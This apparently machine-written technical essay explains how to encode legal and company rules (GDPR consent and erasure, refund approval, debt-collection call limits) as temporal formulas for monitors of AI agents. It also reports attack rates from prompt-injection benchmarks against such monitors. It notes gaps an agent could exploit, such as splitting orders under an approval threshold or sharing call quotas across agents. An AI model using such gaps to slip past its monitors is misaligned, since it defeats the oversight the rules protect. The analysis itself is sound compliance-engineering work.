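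A monitor's power to suppress or cause events comes from how engineers build the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) requires the system to report every observable event and carry out every command to suppress or cause one. Causing an event can do more damage than blocking one. If a labeler mistakes a complaint for an erasure request, a monitor that blocks disclosures causes a delay, while a monitor that orders deletions may destroy data the customer wanted to keep.

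### Rules that compare runs

Suppose the shop also uses an agent to decide applications for store credit. Ana and Ben have the same income and debts but different nationalities. The agent approves Ana and rejects Ben. The company's rule is that applicants with the same finances get the same decision.

No predicate on a single trace can express this rule. Approving both applicants is equal treatment, so a predicate for the rule would have to accept the trace in which Ana is approved and the one in which Ben is approved. Rejecting both is also equal treatment, so it would have to accept the two rejection traces as well. It would then accept Ana's approval and Ben's rejection, which together break the rule.

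A rule about sets of runs is a *hyperproperty*, a concept that *The Oversight Gap* (2026) credits to Clarkson and Schneider (2010). The equal-treatment rule compares runs in pairs:

`for all runs t and u: same_finances(t, u) → same_decision(t, u)`

A checker that reads both logs can find the violation, and the two traces together prove it. The checker can't establish that the agent always complies, because a monitor observes only finitely many of the possible runs (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025). Many applicants will also have no exact match in the log. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, the same 2025 paper, describes a monitor that can build additional traces for comparison, though its test cases come from security and concurrent programs. An auditor of the credit agent could do something similar by resubmitting Ben's application with only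 the nationality changed. Because a language model may give different decisions on the same application, the auditor would have to submit each version many times and compare the approval rates.

The company could instead merge all its credit cases into one long trace. An MFOTL formula could then compare every pair of actual applicants, and a monitor could block Ben's rejection. But this would only make the second decision match the first, even if the first was wrong. The merged trace also doesn't show how the agent would have treated Ben if he'd had another nationality.

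Schneider describes the same difficulty with secret information. Whether a message leaks a secret depends on what the system would have sent if the secret had been different. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the secret file". Such a rule prevents leaks through later messages but also blocks harmless ones.

### Limits on error rates

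"At most 1% of refunds go to the wrong customer" can limit either the refunds paid in a particular month or how error-prone the agent is in general. An auditor can check the monthly limit by counting, once the month is over and someone has established which refunds were wrong. A program can do the arithmetic, since the enforcer in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* accepts rules with counts and averages. Checking the month's error rate after every refund would cause false alarms, because a wrong first refund would make the rate 100% until the next refund.

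Checking the general limit requires a sample of runs and an allowance for chance. Ray's experiments with AgentDojo attacks on a small agent provide realistic figures. Each row covers 949 runs, and the last column applies a hypothetical limit of 1% successful attacks.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Within a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 4.7% | 3.6% to 6.3% | No |
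| Lighter gate | 30 | 3.2% | 2.2% to 4.5% | No |
| Stricter gate | 4 | 0.4% | 0.2% to 1.1% | Not established |

The stricter gate's observed rate is less than half the limit, but the interval still includes rates above 1%. The gate also blocked 78% of calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18%. Seeing no violations may also prove little. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. These calculations also assume that future runs resemble the sample, and an attacker can break that assumption by trying something new.

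### What a verdict discloses

Reporting only that a rule was violated can still reveal personal information. If the shop reports that it broke the consent rule for Ana, the reader learns that she received marketing without valid consent. Outsiders can also learn more by combining yes-or-no answers. Someone who knows that a refund was a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,024 can find the exact amount with ten questions, starting with "was it more than 512?" A company that wants to keep its log private therefore has to limit which predicates outsiders can ask about, and how many.

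A verdict without evidence is also hard to challenge. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) object in *SoK*, their survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that many automated fact-checkers return only a label, so confident mistakes look the same as correct answers. They want each verdict to come with evidence that someone else can check. For an agent's log, a witness provides this evidence, but it exposes part of the log. The witness for the unapproved refund reveals an order number and an amount, and the witness for unequal treatment reveals two people's finances. A company could publish only the event numbers and let an auditor look up the contents.

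"No violation found" is weaker than "satisfied", because part of the rule may still be undecided. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes an audit program that returns the undecided part as a *residual policy*. One example rule requires an organisation to answer a person's request for her own records at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. If the log shows an answer on day 12, the program can confirm that the organisation met the 30-day deadline. The residual policy leaves a person to judge whether an earlier answer was feasible and whether the message contained the records.

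The log may also be inaccurate. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send one, however obscure.

Even with accurate entries, the absence of a warning rules out past violations only if violations come to light within a known time. Bollig calls a system diagnosable with delay D if the observer knows about every fault at most D steps after it occurs, and proves that this is equivalent to the observer of a fault-free run always being able to rule out faults up to the point D steps earlier. Suppose the payment processor lists every refund within two days. If the list on Friday contains no unapproved refund, the auditor can clear all payments made up to Wednesday. If the processor lists every refund eventually but with no time limit, the auditor will learn of each unapproved refund but can never use a clean list to clear the payments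 made up to a particular date.

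## Consent, approval, limits and deadlines worked through

Many procedural duties concern consent, approval, frequency limits or deadlines. A short formula usually captures the obvious meaning of such a rule but gives the wrong result for some ordinary sequence of events. The fix tends to be small once someone has thought of that sequence.

### Consent

Article 6 of the GDPR lets a company process personal data only on one of six legal bases, which include consent, a contract with the person and a legal obligation. Article 7 sets conditions for consent and gives people the right to withdraw it at any time.

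The obvious formula asks for consent at some earlier point:

`always, for all c: market(c) → once consent(c)`

Here `market(c)` is a marketing message to customer c, and `consent(c)` is her agreement to marketing. Hublet and colleagues use a formula of this form, with extra variables for the app, the data and the purpose, as an example of a rule that a monitor can enforce. On the shop log, it passes the email in event 6 despite Ana's withdrawal. The repair uses `since`:

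`always, for all c: market(c) → ((not withdraw(c)) since consent(c))`

This formula flags event 6. If Ana consented again, the agent could write to her again. An email sent between events 1 and 5 would remain compliant, which matches the rule in Article 7(3) that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

The consent predicate that Kahani and colleagues published doesn't check whether consent was withdrawn or which customer gave it. It requires an earlier event of the form `consent(·, p, true)`, where p is the purpose and the dot accepts any value, so Ben's consent would clear an email to Ana if both customers appeared in the same trace. This error can't occur in a chat with one customer, but it could in a nightly job that writes to thousands.

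A consent rule can also cover too much. The shop needs Ana's address to deliver an order she has paid for, and the legal basis for using it is the contract. If the formula covered every use of her data, withdrawing her marketing consent would stop the parcel. The shop can avoid this by listing the purposes that depend on consent:

`always, for all c, p: (use(c, p) and needs_consent(p)) → ((not withdraw(c, p)) since consent(c, p))`

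Someone with legal knowledge has to write that list. The printed formula in Kahani and colleagues' paper exempts only purposes marked as a "legitimate interest", another of the six bases. One of their test agents processes data under a legal obligation, which the formula does not exempt.

The shop must also decide what counts as a consent event. Kahani and colleagues accept only a record from the application's own consent form or database. If a user types "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor treats this as ordinary text. The shop should accept withdrawals in more forms, because Article 7(3) requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. Missing a withdrawal is also the more serious error, since it makes the next marketing email unlawful, while missing a consent only means that an email isn't sent. When Ana writes "please stop these emails" in the chat, a labeler has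 to recognise this as a withdrawal so that the shop can log it.

Timing errors can survive review by lawyers. Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent must "be able to demonstrate that the data subject has consented". DAPRECO, a project that turned most of the GDPR into formulas, used its version of this article to demonstrate a review method involving legal experts. Hublet and colleagues found that the formula imposed the duty only when the person gave consent at the moment the company processed the data. People normally consent earlier, so the duty would hardly ever arise. Adding `once` before the consent event fixed the problem.

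Even the repaired formulas don't check whether the consent was valid. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A log could store the text Ana saw and whether the box was ticked in advance, which would expose some invalid consents. It can't show whether she understood the text or felt free to refuse.

### Approval

The shop's approval rule comes from the company and not from a statute, so the company can choose wording that is easy to check. The earlier formula `pay(o, a) → once approve(o, a)` flags the payment in event 7, but it would still let the agent approve its own refund or rely on an approval from last year. The next version adds the approver and an expiry time:

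```
always, for all o, a:
  pay(o, a) → exists m: once[0,24h] (approve(m, o, a) and manager(m))
```

The condition `manager(m)` belongs inside the brackets, where it applies at the time of the approval. Outside them, it would apply at the time of payment. A valid approval would then lapse if the manager changed jobs before the agent paid, and a junior employee's approval would become valid if she was promoted in that time.

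This version still allows the agent to pay the same refund twice on one approval. To prevent that, the shop can give each approval a number k and require each payment to name it:

```
always, for all o, a, k:
  pay(o, a, k) →
    (exists m: once[0,24h] (approve(m, o, a, k) and manager(m)))
    and not (previous once (exists o2, a2: pay(o2, a2, k)))
```

`previous φ` means that φ was true at the event just before the current one. Without `previous`, `once` would include the current payment, so every payment would violate the rule.

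The shop log has neither clock times nor approval numbers, so a checker can't decide whether event 4 complies with the full formula. It can still report event 7 as a violation, because no manager approved a refund on order 18 at any time.

If the payment processor rejects a payment and the agent tries again, the formula for the single-use rule flags the second attempt. Counting only completed payments would allow the retry, but then two payments sent at the same time could both use one approval. The shop could prevent this by reserving the approval number when an attempt starts and releasing it if the attempt fails. The log would then need an event for each reservation and release.

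#### Two people

A rule may require two people to approve an action. If the formula merely counts approvals, one person can satisfy it by clicking twice. It has to require different people:

```
always, for all x:
  act_on(x) → exists p, q: p ≠ q and once confirm(p, x) and once confirm(q, x)
```

The AI Act contains a duty of this kind for remote biometric identification systems rather than refunds, so x would be one identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 5 forbids the organisation using the system from acting on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Like the Act's logging duties, it takes effect for these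 systems on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of software that finds selected people, such as public figures, in media archives. Suppose an agent at a broadcaster uses such software to identify a politician in old footage, and a second agent adds the name to a public catalogue. The second agent has acted on the identification, but a checker can detect this only if the log records where the name came from.

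Two names in the log also don't prove that two people decided "separately", because the second person may have seen the first person's answer and simply agreed with it. The log could record who opened which result, and the formula could then require that neither person saw the other's answer before deciding. A checker would also need reliable identity records to detect one person using two accounts.

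Article 12, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the logs of these systems to identify the verifiers but not to record their qualifications. An auditor could use a training register and a staff directory to establish that each verifier held a certificate and a suitable role on that day, but somebody would still have to judge whether the certificate amounts to the necessary competence.

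An approval event also doesn't show that the approver read the request. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may have a record of the override but no way to show what information the clinician saw or which version of the model produced the recommendation. The shop could store the screen its manager saw and how long it was open. If she approved after half a second, that would be good evidence that she had not read a page of text, but a screen left open for ten minutes would not prove that she had read it.

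### Rate limits

The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans debt collectors from phoning people repeatedly or continuously with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them. Intent is not in a call log. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes detailed rules under the Act, therefore attached numbers to the ban. The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* presumes that a collector complies if it avoids both of the following:

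- calling a person about a particular debt more than seven times within seven consecutive days;
- calling that person within seven days after a phone conversation about the debt, where the day of the conversation is the first day.

A collector that exceeds either frequency is presumed to violate the ban. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* (2025) has the same wording. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) summarises the agency's plans for new rules, which include no change to that wording.

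The shop log contains no phone calls, so suppose a US collection company uses an agent to phone Ben about an unpaid debt. The obvious check counts his calls in each calendar week. It would allow seven calls from Friday to Sunday and seven more from Monday to Wednesday, which makes 14 calls in six days. The count has to cover the seven days that end with each call:

```
always, for all p, d:
  (number of calls i with once[0,6 days] counted(i, p, d)) ≤ 7
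```

Here p is the person, d is the debt, and each call has its own number i so that the monitor doesn't merge identical calls. The timestamps are dates, so a difference of 0 to 6 covers seven dates. A window of 168 hours would be wrong because it can include part of an eighth date. If the first of seven calls went out at 5 p.m. on 1 April, an eighth at 9 a.m. on 8 April would fall within 168 hours of it, but the rule no longer counts the 1 April call by then.

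The second limit needs its own formula:

`always, for all i, p, d: call(i, p, d) → not once[0,6 days] talked(p, d)`

The CFPB gives dated examples, which make good tests for both formulas.

| Calls about one debt | Calls in the seven-day window | Presumption |
|---|---|---|
| One on 1 April and six more from 2 to 7 April, all unanswered | 7 | The collector complies |
| One on 1 April, two each on 2, 3 and 6 April, and one on 7 April | 8 | The collector violates the ban |
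| One unanswered on 11 August, a conversation on 14 August, and another call on 20 August | 2 | The collector violates the ban, because it called too soon after the conversation |

A conversation that the consumer starts also counts, so the log has to include incoming calls.

#### Calls that don't count

The count excludes calls that did not connect, such as those that reached a busy signal, and calls to certain people, such as the consumer's lawyer. It also excludes calls that the person agreed to in the previous seven days. This consent ends early if the person revokes it or if the collector has another conversation with her about the debt. A formula can express the exclusion in the same way as marketing consent:

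`(not (talked(p, d) or revoked(p, d))) since[0,6 days] agreed(p, d)`

In one of the CFPB's examples, a consumer ends a conversation on Friday by asking the collector to call back. The collector may call on Monday, but if they talk then, it may not call again on Wednesday without new consent. The formula gives these results only if the log records each conversation when it starts. If the log records Friday's conversation at its end, the `talked` event comes after the consent and cancels it.

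The collector sometimes chooses the value of d. If nobody answers, the collector may count the call towards any one of the person's debts, even if it meant to discuss several. The CFPB accepts 21 unanswered calls in a week to someone with three debts, provided that the collector counts seven towards each. An auditor therefore needs a record of which debt the collector assigned to each unanswered call.

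#### Several agents

The rule counts all the calls a debt collector makes, however many agents share the work. A separate monitor for each agent would miss violations. Four agents with their own counters could phone Ben 28 times in a week about the same debt without triggering a warning.

The company therefore has to count calls per person and per debt across all its agents and sessions. Even a shared counter can fail if two agents check it at the same moment. After six calls, both may find that one more is allowed, and Ben receives eight. Dogwood's conditions cover only one session in AgentCore, so they could not keep this count without another program.

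#### What the presumption leaves open

The CFPB doesn't regard the number as a "limit" or "cap", according to Collection Advisor's *CFPB does not impose cap on call frequency clarified by CFPB*. Exceeding it creates a presumption of a violation, which a court or regulator accepts until someone proves otherwise. The checker should therefore output "presumed violation", with the eight calls as the witness.

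Evidence can rebut the presumption in either direction. A collector that stays within seven calls may still lose the presumption if it made six of them on one day, or if the person had already asked it to stop. A monitor could look for some of these patterns, such as two unanswered calls within five minutes. A collector may also justify an eighth call if another law required it, or if it warned the consumer about a late fee that someone else would charge the next day. A "one-time only" discount does not justify the call if the collector could have offered the same discount later, so distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the collector was free to do.

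Blocking every eighth call would keep the collector within the presumption but could break another rule. In one CFPB example, the eighth call tells a homeowner about ways to avoid losing her home, as the rules for mortgage companies require.

An agent that has used up its seven calls could also switch to another channel and send ten emails, because text messages and emails don't count as calls. The seven-call limit covers only how often the collector calls, and a general ban on harassment still applies to everything the collector does. The CFPB considers seven unanswered calls combined with multiple unsolicited emails in the same week likely to be harassment.

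### Deadlines

When Ana asks the shop to erase her data, two articles of the GDPR apply. Article 17 requires the shop to erase the data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent with no other legal basis for keeping the data. Article 12(3) requires the shop to tell her what it has done, without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request. The shop can extend this period by two months if the number or complexity of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell her about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

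The obvious formula, `ask(c) → eventually[0,30d] erase(c)`, has at least three faults. It would flag a lawful extension as a violation, it would pass a shop that erased the data but never told Ana, and it treats every month as 30 days. For a request on 31 January, the window would stay open into March, and for a request on 8 March it would close a day early.

Calendar months don't fit the fixed time windows of MFOTL. The program that logs a request can instead calculate the due dates and record an event when each date has passed. If r is the number of the request, the rule then needs only past operators:

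```
always, for all r: month1_over(r) → once (reply(r) or extend(r))
always, for all r: month3_over(r) → once reply(r)
```

The labeler must mark a message as a `reply` only if it says what the shop did or refused to do, so "we have received your request" doesn't count. The shop also has to make sure the calendar events arrive. If the scheduler crashes and never records `month1_over`, the first formula has nothing to check and can't detect a violation.

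The shop log ends with Ana's request in event 8 and has no dates, so the verdict is "not yet decided". If she made the request on 8 March, the first month would end on 8 April and the third on 8 June.

| What the shop does | Result |
|---|---|
| Erases the data on 20 March and tells Ana on 22 March | Meets the deadline |
| Erases the data on 20 March but never tells Ana | Violation after 8 April |
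| Announces an extension with reasons on 5 April and replies on 1 June | Meets the deadline, if the extension was necessary |
| Announces an extension on 12 April and replies on 1 June | Violation after 8 April |
| Refuses on 2 April because tax law requires it to keep the data | Meets the deadline, but the refusal may be wrong |

These formulas check the reply but not the erasure, so a shop could meet every deadline by falsely telling customers it had deleted their data. A third formula, `reply_erased(r) → once erase(r)`, would catch this.

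One erasure event for the whole customer is also too coarse. Article 17(3) exempts data that a company needs for certain purposes, including a legal obligation or a legal claim. The shop may have to keep the invoice for order 17 for the tax authorities, but it has no similar reason to keep Ana's browsing history. The log therefore needs an entry for each item of data, showing that the shop erased it or why it was kept. The list of items has to come from the shop's databases and from companies that hold copies, since an agent's log mentions only the data the agent used.

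#### After the erasure

Kahani and colleagues check what happens after an erasure and set no deadline for the erasure itself. Their rule is that once an erasure event for person s is in the trace, no later event may disclose an identifier of s:

`always, for all s: erase(s) → always (not mentions(s))`

For MonPoly, they turn this into a description of a violation that looks only at the past: `mentions(s) and once erase(s)`.

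Read literally, the rule conflicts with Article 12(3). After erasing Ana's data, the shop sends the confirmation that the law requires, but the formula flags it because it goes to her email address, which is an identifier. The US debt-collection rule has an explicit exception for the same problem. If a person opts out of electronic messages, the collector may send one confirming the request, provided it contains nothing else. The shop could add a similar exception for a single confirmation.

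The formula also never expires. If Ana opens a new account a year later, the agent could not send her an order confirmation. The repair again uses `since`, so that a violation requires a mention of Ana with no new registration since the erasure:

`mentions(s) and ((not register(s)) since erase(s))`

Neither version can check whether a delay was "undue". If the shop can delete a record with one click, waiting until day 29 may break Article 17 even though the reply arrives on time. A formula also cannot determine whether an extension was necessary, although an auditor could count how often the shop extends the deadline. A shop that extended every deadline would struggle to argue that every request was unusually complex.

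### C-Trace

Kahani and colleagues tested their consent and erasure rules, along with two others, in a monitor called C-Trace. Its traces contain six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. Withdrawal of consent has no separate event. The true-or-false value in a consent event could record a withdrawal, but that would have no effect on the consent predicate, which checks only for an earlier "true".

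C-Trace labels each event with the categories of personal data it carries, such as an email address or date of birth, and with the purposes it serves. The four predicates use these labels. Pattern-matching rules find the data categories. The purposes come from the table of tools, plus any others stated in the user's request. A short policy for each agent lists the permitted purposes and the data needed for each purpose.

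| Predicate | Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | An earlier consent exists for each purpose that needs one | A marketing email to someone who never agreed |
| Purpose limitation | The policy lists every purpose of the event | An export to an analytics system that the policy doesn't mention |
| Data minimisation | Each data category in a tool call is necessary for at least one of its purposes | A refund request that includes a government ID number |
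| Erasure | No event discloses a person's identifier after her erasure | The agent reads back an address from a deleted account |

#### The test agents

The researchers ran C-Trace on four agents. Shopper and Airline are customer-service agents based on published examples from OpenAI. MedAgent, modelled on a Stanford benchmark, looks up patient records. The researchers wrote the fourth, FinAssist, which checks the identity of new bank customers, as the law requires.

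All four used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and carried out requests without refusing. This was deliberate, because a refusal by the model would have made the monitor look better than it was. The success rates without a monitor are therefore a poor guide to how often a more cautious model would break the rules.

Each agent faced 400 hostile conversations, 100 for each predicate. Half used prompts that a program had generated from a few seed requests. The other half began with a prompt from a public collection of attacks, followed by a message naming the tool to call. Each agent also handled 100 harmless conversations. Half of these were chosen to look suspicious, such as one in which a customer volunteers her address.

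The baselines were random blocking, a keyword filter for sensitive data, Microsoft's Presidio tool for detecting personal data, and no monitor at all. The researchers measured random blocking only on harmless conversations, and it interfered with 72% to 88% of them. The table shows the other results for Shopper with prompts from the public collections.

| Protection | Consent attacks that succeeded | Purpose attacks | Excess-data attacks | Erasure attacks | Ordinary conversations blocked |
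|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 100% | 78% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Presidio | 98% | 78% | 6% | 96% | 2% |
| C-Trace, exact labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The keyword filter and Presidio catch excess data because a date of birth or an ID number is visible in a single message. They can't track whether the customer consented or asked for erasure earlier. The keyword filter also blocked 98% of FinAssist's ordinary conversations, because identity checks legitimately involve the data on its list. C-Trace's results were the same for all four agents, and checking an event took a median of 1.8 microseconds.

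The researchers also switched off one predicate at a time. Without the consent predicate, consent attacks on Shopper and FinAssist succeeded every time. Removing the purpose limitation predicate had much less effect, with success rates between 0% and 19%, because using data for an unlisted purpose usually means using it without consent too.

#### Wrong labels

Exact labels are unrealistic, so the researchers randomly deleted data categories from the monitor's input. In a separate test, they added false categories. The table gives the worst result for any agent and predicate.

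| Labels corrupted | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Missing data labels affect even the consent rule, because its formula applies only to events that carry personal data. If C-Trace misses the email address in a marketing call, it treats the call as needing no consent. The purpose limitation check missed no violations at any noise level, but only because the researchers never corrupted the purpose labels. A real labeler could get those wrong too, for example if an agent sent an advertisement through a tool meant for customer support.

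#### Checking the checker

The policy's Python version agreed with its MFOTL version on 400 traces and with its Rego version on 720. This agreement is good evidence against programming errors in the Python monitor, but it can't reveal an omission that all three versions share, such as the missing condition about withdrawal.

To count successful attacks, Kahani and colleagues used a separate program that read the trace and the policy but did not call C-Trace's predicates. They gave a language model the text of the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations that this program had found in unmonitored runs. The model agreed with 88% of them overall: 100% for erasure, 99% for data minimisation, 91% for purpose limitation and 71% for consent. They attribute the lower figure for consent to real uncertainty about when a company needs consent to reuse a customer-support channel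 for another purpose.

The 71% measures agreement with the program that counted attacks, not with C-Trace directly, but for consent that program and C-Trace apply almost the same test of whether a marketing call took place without earlier consent. The judge was GPT-4o mini, the same model that ran the agents. None of the attacks involved a customer who had consented and then withdrawn, so the experiment could not have exposed the error that lets event 6 through.

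## Turning a legal clause into a formula

The formulas in the previous section were translated from ordinary legal text. Take Article 13 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which applies when a customer changes her mind about an online purchase. The shop must refund what she paid without undue delay, and at most 14 days after learning of her decision. It may withhold the refund until the goods arrive or she proves she has sent them, whichever comes first, unless it has offered to collect them itself.

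A translator has to identify who has the duty, what triggers it, which act the clause requires or forbids, what the deadline is and which exceptions apply. Most of these parts become atoms, and each atom needs a record where a program can look it up. In the table, o is an order.

| Part of the clause | In Article 13 | Atom and where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The trader | None, as long as the shop sells only its own goods |
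| Trigger | The customer withdraws from the purchase | `cancel(o)`, from a web form or a message |
| Required act | The trader refunds all payments, including standard delivery | `refund(o)`, from the payment processor |
| Deadline | 14 days after the trader learns of the withdrawal | `day14_over(o)`, from a scheduler that starts at `cancel(o)` |
| Exception | The goods have not arrived and the customer has not proved that she sent them | `returned(o)`, from the warehouse, and `proof(o)`, from her messages |
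| Limit on the exception | The trader offered to collect the goods | `collect_offer(o)`, from the agent's messages |

The rule for an ordinary refund then becomes:

```
always, for all o:
  (day14_over(o) and once (returned(o) or proof(o) or collect_offer(o)))
    → once refund(o)
```

If a parcel arrives on day 20, the shop can no longer hold the money back, but Article 13 doesn't give a new number of days for paying. The shop has to choose one. If it chooses three, late parcels need this formula:

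```
always, for all o:
  ((returned(o) or proof(o)) and once day14_over(o))
    → (once refund(o) or eventually[0,3d] refund(o))
```

The three days are the shop's reading of "without undue delay", and a court might consider them too long.

The translator must also choose how the checker treats a missing fact. In the formula for ordinary refunds, a missing `returned(o)` counts as false. If the warehouse scanner fails, the checker reports that the shop owes nothing, so the shop benefits from a gap in its own records. Counting a missing `returned(o)` as true would cause false alarms instead. The checker can also return "unknown", as each check does when an input is missing in *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks a model's reasoning and tool calls as it works.

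A live monitor still has to do something when the answer is unknown. Blocking the action is a cautious default for a prohibition, such as the ban on unapproved refunds. Blocking doesn't help with a duty to act, because withholding Ana's refund would violate that duty.

### From Article 14 to a purchase order

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes the path from a law to a running check in four stages: article, obligation, constraint and runtime check. SARC is a design for agents in which a company declares each constraint in a fixed format and the software enforces it. Besanson's main example is an agent that places purchase orders under Article 14 of the AI Act:

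1. The article requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use.
2. The company decides what this means for its agent. A person must approve any order above 50,000 euros within 600 seconds, and the system refuses the order if nobody answers.
3. Engineers write a constraint with five fields: its legal source, its class, the predicate, the point at which the software checks it, and the response.
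4. Before each tool call, a program checks whether the tool creates purchase orders and whether the amount is at least 50,000 euros.

Besanson considers each step mechanical once the previous one is fixed, but admits that getting from the article to the obligation requires interpretation, and that legal scholars dispute it. The figures of 50,000 euros and 600 seconds both come from that step. Article 14 mentions neither, and another company could reasonably choose 5,000 euros and a day.

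The mechanical steps can also change the meaning slightly. The company's reading covers orders "above" the threshold, while the predicate also stops an order of exactly 50,000 euros. This is harmless here because the predicate is stricter. A more serious gap is that the predicate checks each order separately, so an agent could buy goods worth 90,000 euros in two orders of 45,000 without asking anyone.

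In a simulated purchasing task, SARC let through no violations of its hard constraints when the predicates were exact. This shows that the software enforced the constraints the company had declared, but not that those constraints satisfied the AI Act. Besanson agrees, and calls a system that follows a legally incorrect specification "auditable but not compliant".

### Exceptions, permissions and repair duties

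Laws often state a general rule in one place and an exception in another. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never removes a conclusion, so "nobody may collect this data" and "the police may collect this data" contradict each other. Lawyers resolve the conflict by letting the exception override the rule. A plain formula can only get the same result if the translator writes the exception into the rule, as in "nobody except the police may collect this data". The same is true in the policy language Cedar, because a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy. In both cases, each new exception requires editing the original rule.

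No run can violate a permission, but permissions still affect what a checker must check, because they switch off prohibitions and other clauses may depend on them.

A third difficulty is the duty that arises only when someone breaches another duty. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) gives the textbook example. A man ought not to steal. If he steals, he ought to be punished, and if he doesn't steal, he ought not to be punished. In the example, he does steal. A simple formalisation of these statements implies both that he ought to be punished, because he stole, and that he ought not to be, because he ought not to have stolen. Rules for repairing a breach, such as a requirement to notify people after a data leak, have the same structure.

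#### Governatori's Privacy Act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, combines all three difficulties in a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law:

- **Section 1:** nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
- **Section 2:** destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- **Section 3:** nobody may collect medical information unless the law permits them to collect personal information.

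The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose an agent without a court order collects Ana's address and her blood test results, then destroys the address unread. Destroying the address excuses collecting it. But the agent never had permission to collect personal information, so section 3 still forbids collecting the blood test results. Governatori put the scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

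Governatori then translates the Act into LTL. A prohibition becomes "always not". An act is permitted if no rule prohibits it, so a permission becomes "not always not", which is equivalent to "eventually". The table lists the four formulas with more readable names and the result for the agent's run.

| What the formula represents | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on personal information, with its defence | `not order → (always (not personal) or eventually (personal and eventually destroyed))` | True, because the agent destroyed the address |
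| Permission under a court order | `order → eventually personal` | True, because there is no order |
| The ban on medical information | `always (not personal) → always (not medical)` | True, because the agent collected personal information |
| Permission to collect medical information | `eventually personal → eventually medical` | True, because the agent collected both |

All four formulas are true of an illegal run, so a checker would pass it. The formula for the medical ban applies only to runs in which nobody collects personal information. An agent could therefore escape the ban by breaking section 1 first. The last formula also turns a permission to collect medical data into a duty, so an agent that has a court order and collects only an address would violate the formula while acting lawfully.

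#### The reply in plain temporal logic

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame this result on the reading of "permitted" as "eventually", not on LTL. They describe the violating runs directly:

`eventually (not order and (medical or (personal and not eventually destroyed)))`

This formula matches the agent's run because the agent collected medical information without an order. A second formula matches fully compliant runs, and a third matches runs in which the agent repaired every breach. Every possible run matches exactly one of the three, so a checker can report repaired breaches separately from full compliance.

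The formula would need changes before a monitor could use it on a real log. Destruction could always come later, so the monitor could never report that the agent had failed to repair a breach. One act of destruction would also excuse the collection of a hundred earlier records. Alechina and colleagues suggest adding a time limit and a condition that nobody reads the data before its destruction. In MFOTL, with r for a record and an invented limit of one day, the rule for personal information could be:

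```
always, for all r:
  (personal(r) and not authorised(r)) → ((not read(r)) until[0,24h] destroy(r))
```

Governatori concedes that the argument defeats only one encoding. But he considers a formula useless if it is built by sorting the runs first, because people have already done the legal reasoning by the time they write it. This objection is too strong for monitoring, where a lawyer can sort a few kinds of run once and a program can then apply the result to millions of logs.

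The objection is stronger when the law changes. Alechina and colleagues replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with "has a court order", so their formula contains no permission. If parliament also allowed collection in a medical emergency, someone would have to find and edit every formula that relied on this replacement. In a logic with permissions, the translator could add one rule about emergencies, and the permission to collect medical information would follow from section 3.

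#### Logics made for norms

Deontic logics have operators for "obligatory" and "permitted", but these alone don't solve the problem, since Governatori reports that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic. Defeasible logics let one rule override another, which matches how laws use exceptions.

Input/output logic is another option. It treats a norm as a pairing of conditions with consequences instead of a statement that is true or false. DAPRECO, the project that formalised much of the GDPR, uses a form of this logic. Wiles (2026) reports in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that DAPRECO contains 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 definitions, such as who counts as an adult. Definitions make up almost two thirds of the rules. Wiles implemented the core of the logic in a general-purpose programming language but left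 out reasoning about what a person must do after a violation.

A company could combine a defeasible logic, to work out which duties apply at each event, with a temporal monitor, to check whether the agent fulfilled them in time. For a short policy with few exceptions, writing the exceptions into temporal formulas by hand is probably simpler.

### One speed limit and 52 programmers

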